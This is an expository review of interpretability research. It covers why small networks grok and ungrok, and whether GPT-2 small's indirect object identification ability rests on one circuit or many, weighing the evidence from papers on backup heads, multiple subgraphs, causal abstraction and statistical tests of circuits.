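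I think Clock and Pizza networks differ in how they combine their two inputs, but don't solve the problem in unrelated ways. The better description depends on what we want to predict. The account they share is enough to predict which wrong answers will score nearly as well as the right one, but to predict which pairs of numbers a network will get wrong after losing all but one of its circles, we need to know whether it is a Clock or a Pizza.

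## Memorising and generalising circuits

Networks that learn clock arithmetic usually memorise their training examples long before they can answer new ones. A common explanation is that the network contains two circuits, one that memorises the examples and one that computes the answer, and that the second gradually replaces the first. Rival explanations either don't involve two circuits or give a different reason for the change.

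### A long delay before generalising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In their best-known run, a network trained on half the table answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to answer nearly all of it correctly. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

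With large training sets, accuracy on new examples rose together with training accuracy, but the delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. On a task that combined shuffles of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table took 40 to 50% longer to generalise for each further 1% of data removed. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. But the best-known run used no weight decay, so an explanation of grokking must also cover training without it.

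### Measuring the two circuits

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies they had found in their trained network to follow both circuits through training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only waves at those frequencies remain in its logits, so it tracks the generalising circuit. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those waves are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should affect them little.

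| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network was therefore gradually coming to rely on these frequencies thousands of epochs before its test results improved. Such a gradual shift can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Suppose that, for an unseen pair of numbers, the periodic part of the logits puts the right answer 3 ahead of a wrong one, while the rest of the logits puts the wrong answer 8 ahead. The network gets this pair wrong until the wrong answer's lead in the rest of the logits falls below 3. Chughtai and colleagues found the same sequence in networks that combine permutations.

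Both measures divide the network's outputs, not its components, and the memorising circuit is whatever remains after removing the five frequencies. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used a similar division and warned that it is unreliable. Both circuits favour the right answer on training examples, so the periodic part can include some of the memorising circuit's contribution. In some of their runs, the leftover part gave large negative logits to the right answers on training examples, although a memorising circuit should favour those answers.

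Another weakness is that Nanda and colleagues took the frequencies from the finished network. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) avoids this by applying the same division to a task whose correct rule, a checkerboard pattern on a 48 × 48 grid, is known in advance.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the circuits among a network's neurons. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and received strings of 40 values, each 1 or −1. It had to learn to output the product of the values at three fixed positions, without being told which positions. They removed neurons from the trained network, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and found the smallest set that still gave all the same predictions. In five runs, this set contained six or eight neurons.

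These few neurons were largely inactive while the network was memorising. Shortly before it generalised, their weights grew rapidly, and soon afterwards they could reproduce the network's predictions on their own. The other neurons' weights decayed, and their predictions became less accurate. Merrill and colleagues conclude that a sparse subnetwork competes with a dense one and comes to dominate the network's predictions.

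Some of this growth follows from the method, because neurons chosen for their large final weights tend to be those whose weights grew. Merrill and colleagues compared them with random sets of neurons, but that does not correct for this selection effect. It is more informative that so few neurons were enough and that their growth coincided with generalisation.

The dense subnetwork may do more than memorise. In a separate experiment on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a memorised sum. On division, where order matters, accuracy was near zero. Merrill and colleagues infer that the network had already learned that order does not matter in addition, so they describe this stage as "not exactly memorizing".

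### Why weight decay would favour the generalising circuit

Varma and colleagues asked why a network would replace a circuit that already gets every training example right. With weight decay, training minimises

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where θ is the list of all the weights, ‖θ‖ is its length, or parameter norm, and α is the strength of the weight decay. Cross-entropy measures error on the training examples. It keeps falling as the right answer's logit pulls further ahead, even when every answer is already correct.

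Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The network can therefore lower its loss by shifting towards whichever circuit produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Varma and colleagues call this circuit more efficient. If it is the generalising circuit, weight decay will strengthen it and weaken the memorising one.

This explains the switch but not the delay, which also requires the network to learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one. In a simulation with two hand-built circuits, Varma and colleagues saw grokking when the generalising circuit was both slower to develop and more efficient. There was no delay when the two circuits developed equally fast, and the network never generalised when the generalising circuit was less efficient. They leave open why generalising circuits develop more slowly in real networks.

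Efficiency should depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit must store something for almost every new example, while a generalising circuit already gets new examples right. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, generalising takes a squared norm of 400 however many examples there are, and memorising takes 0.4 per example. Memorising then takes 200 with 500 examples, which is less than generalising takes, and 800 with 2,000 examples, which is more. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should not change the critical size.

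To compare the efficiency of the two circuits, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data to make nearly all their logits periodic. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed the same norm regardless of dataset size. The results varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. The experiment supports the claim about efficiency, but it compared separate networks, so it does not show that both circuits exist in one network.

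### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The efficiency account predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise. If a network that has grokked continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising and should take over. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They predicted that it would set in sharply around the critical size and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy.

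They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and then continued training on small subsets. In one set of experiments, they used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten runs each. With the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They also found this effect, called ungrokking, on many other tasks, usually at a subset size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

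Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn from new examples, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In ungrokking, however, the experimenters only removed old examples. Catastrophic forgetting also gives no particular reason to expect a sharp threshold that stays the same when weight decay changes. Ungrokking is therefore strong evidence that the relative efficiency of the two solutions matters when weight decay is present.

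Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, but the theory does not settle whether the network will use one or both. In the simulation, a circuit of strength w has a squared norm proportional to w^(2/κ), where κ plays the role of the number of layers. Suppose two equally efficient circuits must produce a total logit of 10, and the constant of proportionality is 1. If κ is 1, the total squared norm is 100 with one circuit and 50 with both used equally, so using both gives the smaller norm. If κ is 4, the totals are about 3.2 and 4.5, so using only one gives the smaller norm.

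If the network uses both circuits, it should show what Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial accuracy. They trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended at partial accuracy, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for a time and then generalised fully. One remained at about 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%. Semi-grokking supports the theory less than ungrokking does, because its absence would not have refuted the theory. Varma and colleagues also expect that many of the networks that ended at partial accuracy would have generalised fully with more training.

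The experiments also suggest that there is no single critical size. Networks that had already grokked kept about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, while a new network needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. If only efficiency determined the final balance between the circuits, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

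### Lazy training

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already linked grokking to the size of a network's weights. They found that training loss is typically low for any sufficiently large weight norm, while test loss is low only for norms in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before it generalises. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules.

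Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that large starting weights matter for a different reason. In lazy training, a network fits its data while hardly changing its features, the internal responses that its output combines. If w₀ is the list of starting weights, its output is roughly

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

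This is a linear model built on the network's initial features. If those features suit the task poorly, the network can fit the training examples but will not generalise until it learns better ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature learning "rich training".

Large starting weights make training lazy, and so does multiplying the network's output by a large number, because small changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues eliminated grokking on handwritten digits by reducing this multiplier without changing the starting weights, and did the same with the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. But that transformer stopped behaving like a linear model very early in training and still grokked, so they describe the change from lazy to rich training as sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

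Their simplest example shows why tracking two parts of the output is weak evidence of two circuits. A network with one layer of neurons was trained to learn a purely quadratic function. Each neuron turned its input h into h + (ε/2)h², where ε is a small constant, so the network's output was the sum of a linear and a quadratic part. At first, training adjusted the linear part to fit the training examples, which raised the test error. Later the linear part shrank and the quadratic part came to match the target.

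Every neuron contributed to both parts, but a researcher who tracked the two parts would see something like one circuit rising and another declining. Excluded and restricted loss could change in the same way whether a network contains two modules or one set of neurons that gradually changes its features, so they do little to distinguish these explanations. The small set of neurons that Merrill and colleagues found is better evidence that two circuits exist, at least in their network.

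The delay alone is even weaker evidence, because *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden neurons that could form two circuits.

Kumar and colleagues accept the efficiency account's two circuits, which they compare to lazy and rich training, and agree that the generalising solution comes later. But they disagree that the network switches to this solution because it needs a smaller norm. In two of their tasks, networks trained without weight decay grokked while their norm increased.

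Their account also limits grokking to a range of dataset sizes. In the quadratic task, the network never generalised with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without delay with 500. But the account does not predict ungrokking, where a network goes back to memorising after some examples are removed, because the good features it already has will still fit the remaining examples.

### Numerical errors

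Kumar and colleagues' main examples used squared error, which stops rewarding larger outputs once they match their targets. With cross-entropy, networks often fail to grok unless researchers add weight decay or something similar. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to rounding errors.

Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can lower its cross-entropy by making all its logits larger, without changing its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that training steps soon pointed largely in this direction, especially in the output layer. Calculating the loss involves summing e^z over every logit z. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, if the right answer's logit is about 17 above that of its only competitor, the competitor's term is too small to change the sum. The loss then becomes exactly zero, and the example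 no longer pushes the right answer's logit up. If this happens to enough examples, learning stops before the network generalises.

Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation with several changes to training:

- 64-bit arithmetic, which can register much smaller terms, delayed the errors and let networks generalise further on datasets of intermediate size.
- A replacement for e^z that grows much more slowly let networks grok without weight decay on 40% of the sums modulo 113. Their parameter norm rose substantially.
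- A training method that removes the part of each step that only rescales the weights eliminated most of the delay. On modular subtraction, one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

These are good tests because each acts on one part of the proposed mechanism. They show that rounding errors can prevent grokking and that growing logits can cause the delay, but not which circuits the network contains. Prieto and colleagues found that networks that grokked without weight decay used only a few frequencies, much as Nanda and colleagues' network did, but they describe this evidence as "very superficial".

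The explanation also predicts a different threshold for dataset size than the efficiency account does. Small datasets are easier to memorise, so the errors start earlier, and below a certain size a network without weight decay stops learning before it has generalised at all. More precise arithmetic should lower that size. In the efficiency account, the critical size depends on how efficient the two solutions are, so precision should not affect it.

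### What remains of the efficiency account

Networks can grok without weight decay, but this does not refute the idea that they move towards more efficient circuits. Varma and colleagues call their account incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. This would explain why grokking usually takes longer when weight decay is weak or absent.

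The suggestion has some theoretical support. In many networks, multiplying every weight by the same number multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that number. Prieto and colleagues note that, for such networks, earlier work proved that gradient descent with cross-entropy keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the norm after training accuracy reaches 100%. This is close to increasing efficiency, so a rising norm is compatible with the efficiency account if the logits rise even faster.

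Kumar and colleagues' examples are harder to explain in this way, because squared error does not keep falling as logits grow. Still, their networks fitted the training data imperfectly in the early phase, so a higher norm later does not establish that generalising requires a larger norm at the same loss. Comparing the norms of memorising and generalising networks at equal loss, as Varma and colleagues did at equal logits, would be a fairer test.

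| Account | Does it predict two circuits? | Does it predict a critical dataset size? | Does it cover grokking without weight decay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | It assumes them | Yes, including ungrokking | Only if training has another preference for efficiency |
| Sparse against dense (Merrill and colleagues) | Yes, in largely separate neurons | No | No, since it attributes the sparsity to weight decay |
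| Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | No, only two phases of training | A range of sizes for grokking, but not ungrokking | Yes |
| Numerical errors (Prieto and colleagues) | No | Only one that depends on numerical precision | Yes |

The account of Varma and colleagues fits well with that of Merrill and colleagues. Lazy training and growing logits could also explain why generalising is slow at first, which the efficiency account assumes. Only the efficiency account predicts ungrokking. Repeating the ungrokking experiment on networks that grok without weight decay would show whether gradient descent alone can favour the more efficient solution. If so, these networks should eventually return to memorising when the dataset is small enough. If they keep generalising, the efficiency account probably applies only where something penalises large weights.

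### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about the cause of grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, describes a memorising solution that gives way to a generalising circuit, after which the network removes the memorising components. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) instead lists as hypotheses a drift towards simpler solutions, lazy training, and an early preference for low-frequency patterns. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

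The idea of two phases now has a firmer mathematical basis. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that ends in the lazy solution, a slow phase that leads to the rich one, and how weight decay can trigger or speed up the change between them. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that the norm and grokking are often correlated but that the causal relationship is unclear. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) says earlier work had not explained why grokking is delayed for so long.

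*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that the delay in grokking can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar. In the simple model it analyses, grokking can occur without weight decay, and the model can learn the useful pattern almost perfectly while leftovers from fitting irrelevant detail still keep its test accuracy down. This resembles the last phase that Nanda and colleagues observed, when test loss fell only after the generalising circuit had formed, but in this model the useful pattern and the leftovers need not belong to separate circuits.

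## Many circuits for one task

The networks in the last section may contain separate circuits for memorising and generalising, but in a pretrained language model it isn't clear that even one narrow ability belongs to a single circuit. The most studied case is indirect object identification, the GPT-2 small task on which Makelov and colleagues tested their patches. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers published a circuit for this task in 2022, and later work has found many other parts of the same model that can do it. If many parts can each do the task, finding one that can is weak evidence that the model normally relies on it.

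### The circuit published in 2022

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates. In 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 across all the sentences.

They worked backwards from the output with path patching. This replaces a head's activation with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths, which separates the head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

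| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
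| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. If this is right, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model favour the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model detects repetition, but it doesn't show which heads do so.

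The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues set all other attention heads to their average activations. They left every MLP layer in place, so the circuit does not fully explain the computation. The model could not do the task when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They labelled the eight most influential of these as backup heads. Four already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, but the others did not, and one of those copied the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model developed backup heads because of dropout, which trains a model to work without some of its parts.

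Backup heads expose a weakness of faithfulness as a test. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Each circuit is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one misses half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compare the results. Under that explanation, the model should fail if we remove everything in the first circuit, but it still succeeds because the second circuit is intact.

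The published circuit did well in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use.

### Two subgraphs with few shared edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that most circuit research assumes each task has one privileged mechanism, which a good search should find. They call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, and they looked for counterexamples by searching for circuits that differ as much as possible.

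They treated GPT-2 small as a graph whose edges carry information between attention heads and perceptron layers. They wanted a small subgraph that could do the task with every other edge set to zero, which they call a sheaf. Their search leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a mask that keeps or drops each edge. For every edge e it adjusts a number l_e, and σ(l_e), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favours keeping that edge. The search minimises

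loss = fidelity + λ_s · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λ_o · overlap

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the completeness term penalises subgraphs whose removal leaves the rest of the model able to do the task. Sparsity is the average of σ(l_e) over all edges. Overlap is the sum of σ(l_e) over only the edges that an earlier subgraph used, divided by the total number of edges. An edge from the earlier subgraph therefore has a penalty weight of λ_s + λ_o instead of λ_s, so the search reuses it only if it helps enough to outweigh the extra penalty.

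This produced two subgraphs that both chose the right name every time. Subgraph A had 1,158 edges (3.56% of the total) and subgraph B had 1,289 (3.97%). They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance.

A and B share 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges. If B were a random selection of them, each edge in A would have a 3.97% chance of also being in B, so the two would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The standard deviation is between 6 and 7 edges, so 96 would almost never occur by chance. The search selected some of the same edges again even though it was penalised for doing so.

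Some of this excess may not be specific to the task, because any working subgraph has to connect the input to the output. A better baseline would use random subgraphs with the same number of edges into each component.

When Chen and colleagues searched twice without the overlap penalty, the two subgraphs shared 292 of 1,576 edges (18.5%), compared with about 27 expected by chance. The 4.1% overlap shows how different two working subgraphs can be, but an ordinary search reuses edges much more often.

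The overlap between A and B rises to 64.2% when counting components instead of edges, mostly because each subgraph contains so many of the components. A includes 67.7% of them and B 73.0%, so random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. The higher figure is therefore only weak evidence that A and B use the same parts with different wiring.

### Twenty subgraphs and three edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The subgraphs averaged 99.6% accuracy and about 930 edges each. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one subgraph, only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 did. They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. They found similarly small intersections for several grammar tasks, for the task of completing the documentation of Python functions, and in a second language model, Pythia-160M.

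The falling overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding a subgraph can never increase the number of edges common to all of them or reduce the number that appear in at least one, so the ratio can only fall or stay the same. If the 20 subgraphs were random selections of this size, we would expect practically no edges to be common to all of them and about 14,300 to appear in at least one. The actual subgraphs have 11 edges in common and use half as many in total as expected by chance, which are signs of considerable agreement.

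The 11 common edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched within them and found a three-edge subgraph that scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first perceptron layer, from there to the information that head 10.7 copies, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the head with index 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. When they excluded these three edges, their search no longer found subgraphs that scored above 80% on the full task.

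Chen and colleagues reply that the three edges, which look like a privileged core, stop looking essential once the task is divided in two. The recipient's name comes first in half the sentences ("Mary and John … John gave") and second in the other half ("John and Mary … John gave"). When they searched each half separately, still without the three edges, they found small subgraphs that performed well.

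However, the divided tasks may be easier. If the recipient always comes first, a subgraph can score 100% by copying the first name, without detecting that the other name occurs twice. These searches therefore don't show that the model can identify indirect objects in general without the three edges.

The three-edge subgraph also may not show how the model normally works. The only attention head it has available to produce the right answer is head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues classified as a negative name mover because it lowers the right name's logit in the intact model.

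The subgraph may be counting names. With no input to determine where it attends, the head should attend equally to every earlier token. If each mention of a name lowers that name's logit by the same amount, John's logit falls twice as much as Mary's, so the subgraph favours Mary. This can be tested with prompts in which both names occur twice. The subgraph should then do little better than guessing, although the intact model is still right about 77% of the time.

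### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In a language model, researchers can only sample the possible subgraphs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every subgraph. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit in this network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate such as AND or OR, requiring the gates' values to match the neurons' activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

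They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be written as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x", and the two versions use different intermediate values. To test whether the network computes such a value, researchers use an interchange intervention. For the input (1, 0), they replace the activations thought to represent "x or y" with those from the input (0, 0) and check whether the output changes from 1 to 0, as it would in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

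Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms. Both achieved perfect accuracy, with 159 ways in total to map one or the other onto the neurons. This test is stricter than matching the network's outputs, but it did not identify a single algorithm or a single location.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search covered only the sparser circuits. The median number of mappings from algorithms to neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

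Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute between one and four logic gates at once, and found significantly fewer explanations of a network's behaviour as the number of gates increased. This makes sense, because XOR alone has only four combinations of inputs, and many circuits can give the same outputs for all four.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical argument for expecting the same in language models. As a model grows, the number of possible subgraphs grows much faster than the number of outputs that can be told apart to a given precision, so eventually two subgraphs must give nearly the same outputs. But two subgraphs can agree with each other and both be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the subgraphs stay close to the full model and that the effects of edges are approximately additive. Additivity is plausible when a researcher removes a few edges, but much less so when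 only 4% remain.

### Mapping an algorithm onto almost any network

Interchange interventions belong to an approach called causal abstraction, under which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. To make these interventions, researchers usually convert the activations into new coordinates and back with a linear map, as Saha and colleagues did for their ablations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

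In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can map any algorithm perfectly onto any network. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and, roughly, that a layer's activations can lead to any of the possible outputs.

We can think of the map in the proof as a pair of lookup tables. If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, the first table can use that pattern to identify the input and list the intermediate values the algorithm would have computed. After the intervention, the second table can choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network passes every test because the tables carry out the algorithm for it.

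In experiments, Sutter and colleagues mapped an algorithm for indirect object identification onto randomly initialised language models with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They also mapped it onto the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. With an unrestricted map, then, perfect accuracy is about equally likely whether or not the network has learned the algorithm, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

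Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but assumes that the network represents the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, so the restriction could hide a real mechanism. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, but their finding that simpler maps became sufficient for perfect accuracy as training progressed may help. A simple map that succeeds on a trained network and fails on an untrained one would therefore be much better evidence than perfect accuracy alone.

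### Whether the search finds circuits or builds them

The result for random models suggests the objection that a search for masks might assemble a circuit from useful pieces instead of finding one the model already used. Chen and colleagues did not change any weights, but choosing which of 32,500 edges to keep is itself a powerful kind of training, since there are more than 10^2,000 ways to choose 1,158 of them. Béna and Goodman also had to allow for this risk.

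A researcher could measure this by running the same search, with the same limit on the number of edges, on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Random baselines have already changed how researchers interpret clusters and autoencoder features, and this one matters at least as much. If the search often succeeded on untrained models, finding A and B would be weak evidence about what GPT-2 learned. Chen and colleagues report results labelled "Random Init", but these used random starting masks on the trained model.

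Another part of the objection is that the subgraphs only have to rank one name above the other, whatever they predict about every other word. Chen and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning, a different method that learns masks. With only a task-specific loss, the lowest overlap between two of its circuits was 6.4%. This rose to 34.0% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues think the stricter loss retains edges that have nothing to do with the task. It may, but it also rules out circuits that reach the right name while disturbing the model's other predictions.

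The choice of ablation matters too. Setting an edge to zero can give later components inputs that they never receive in normal use, and doing this to 96% of edges may leave the remaining components working in unfamiliar conditions. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because they found its results noisy. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches with ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time, while varying the order in which it considered the heads in each layer:

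| Value given to removed edges | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from another sentence | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

When ablation used values from another sentence instead of zeros, the share of edges that appeared in every circuit rose from 4% to 29%. More realistic ablation makes the circuits smaller and much more alike, but it does not remove the problem, because an arbitrary change in the order of the search still altered the circuit.

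### Which route the intact model uses

Even if GPT-2 learned several sufficient routes, it might use only one in normal operation. Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that their subgraphs, unlike backup heads, are already active in the ordinary model. But running a subgraph by itself shows only that it can do the task, not that the full model normally uses it.

The results for the two subgraphs also don't fit a simple picture of parallel routes. When Chen and colleagues removed A's edges, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. When they removed B's edges, it fell to 45.8%. In Wang and colleagues' example of two parallel circuits, removing either one does no harm. Here, both subgraphs may depend on the edges they share, or the rest of the model may interfere when only one is missing. The search also favoured this pattern, because its completeness term penalises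 any subgraph whose removal leaves the model able to do the task.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three core edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, removing any two reduced it to 31.3–31.6%, and removing all three to 31.2%. They take this as evidence that none of the edges is indispensable.

The pattern is odd because the three edges form a single chain, so cutting one should already block it. The extra damage from a second cut must therefore involve other paths through the same components, or the unnatural inputs that zero ablation creates. Accuracy would have fallen to about 50% if the cuts had only removed information about the names, but it fell to 31%, which means the damaged model is systematically biased towards the wrong name.

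Interventions that use realistic activations give clearer evidence. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on other sentences, leaving the rest of the model to run as usual. These heads carry two signals, one about where the repeated name first occurred and one about which name it is. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

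where each signal is 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the actual difference changed from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

If the intact model had another strong route that avoided these four heads, that route should have kept favouring the right name, and the reversal should have been far from complete. This suggests to me that most of the information about the repeated name normally passes through the four heads, even if many sets of edges could carry it in and out of them.

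A similar experiment could test Chen and colleagues' claim directly. In the intact model, a researcher could patch only the edges that belong to A and not B, using activations from a sentence in which Mary and John swap roles, and then do the same for the edges that belong only to B. Together with the search on untrained models, this would separate three explanations:

| Explanation | Search on an untrained model | Patching each subgraph's own edges |
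|---|---|---|
| The model normally uses both routes | Fails | Both patches weaken the right answer |
| It uses one, and the other is a spare | Fails | Only one patch does |
| The search built both routes | Often succeeds | Neither patch needs to have much effect |

If neither patch had an effect, that might still be because the two subgraphs share the edges that matter, so the researcher would need to patch the shared edges separately.

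### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They developed three strict ones:

- Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often on random examples.
- Independence requires that, after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
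- Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges on a random path added to it.

The three tests were applied to two hand-built circuits and four found in trained transformers. The hand-built circuits passed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects and a circuit for comparing years failed all three.

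Failing equivalence is not always serious. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every sentence would be an excellent approximation, but it would fail because the model would outscore it every time. Failing independence is more relevant here, because it shows that the rest of the model still carries information related to the task, as we should expect if the model has other routes or backup heads. But a circuit could also fail independence if both sets of scores depend on something unrelated to the mechanism, such as how common the names are.

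Shi and colleagues also compared circuits with random subgraphs, which is an easier test to pass. They report that the circuits from trained models were far from random, even though two of them could lose 20% of their edges with little effect. But random subgraphs are too easy to beat for circuits found by learning a mask, because the search selected the mask for its performance. The reference set should instead contain the best subgraphs that the same search finds in untrained models.

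None of these tests shows that a circuit is unique. Two different circuits could each match the model, contain no unnecessary edges and beat every random subgraph. The independence test comes closest, because if two separate circuits each kept working without the other, both would fail it. Applying it to A and B would be more informative than measuring the model's accuracy after removing each one, since a damaged model can score near 50% and still retain information about the task.

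### Whether a circuit needs to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets researchers predict or control a model's behaviour. They cite a defence of subspace patching, made partly on these grounds in response to Makelov and colleagues' work on misleading patches. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

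This reply is convincing for some kinds of control. Someone who wants GPT-2 to choose the other name can reverse the signals from the S-inhibition heads, even if other circuits would also have been sufficient for the task. But someone who wants to remove the ability has to find every route that could replace the one they disable. Ablating the name movers is not enough, since it leaves 95% of the logit difference.

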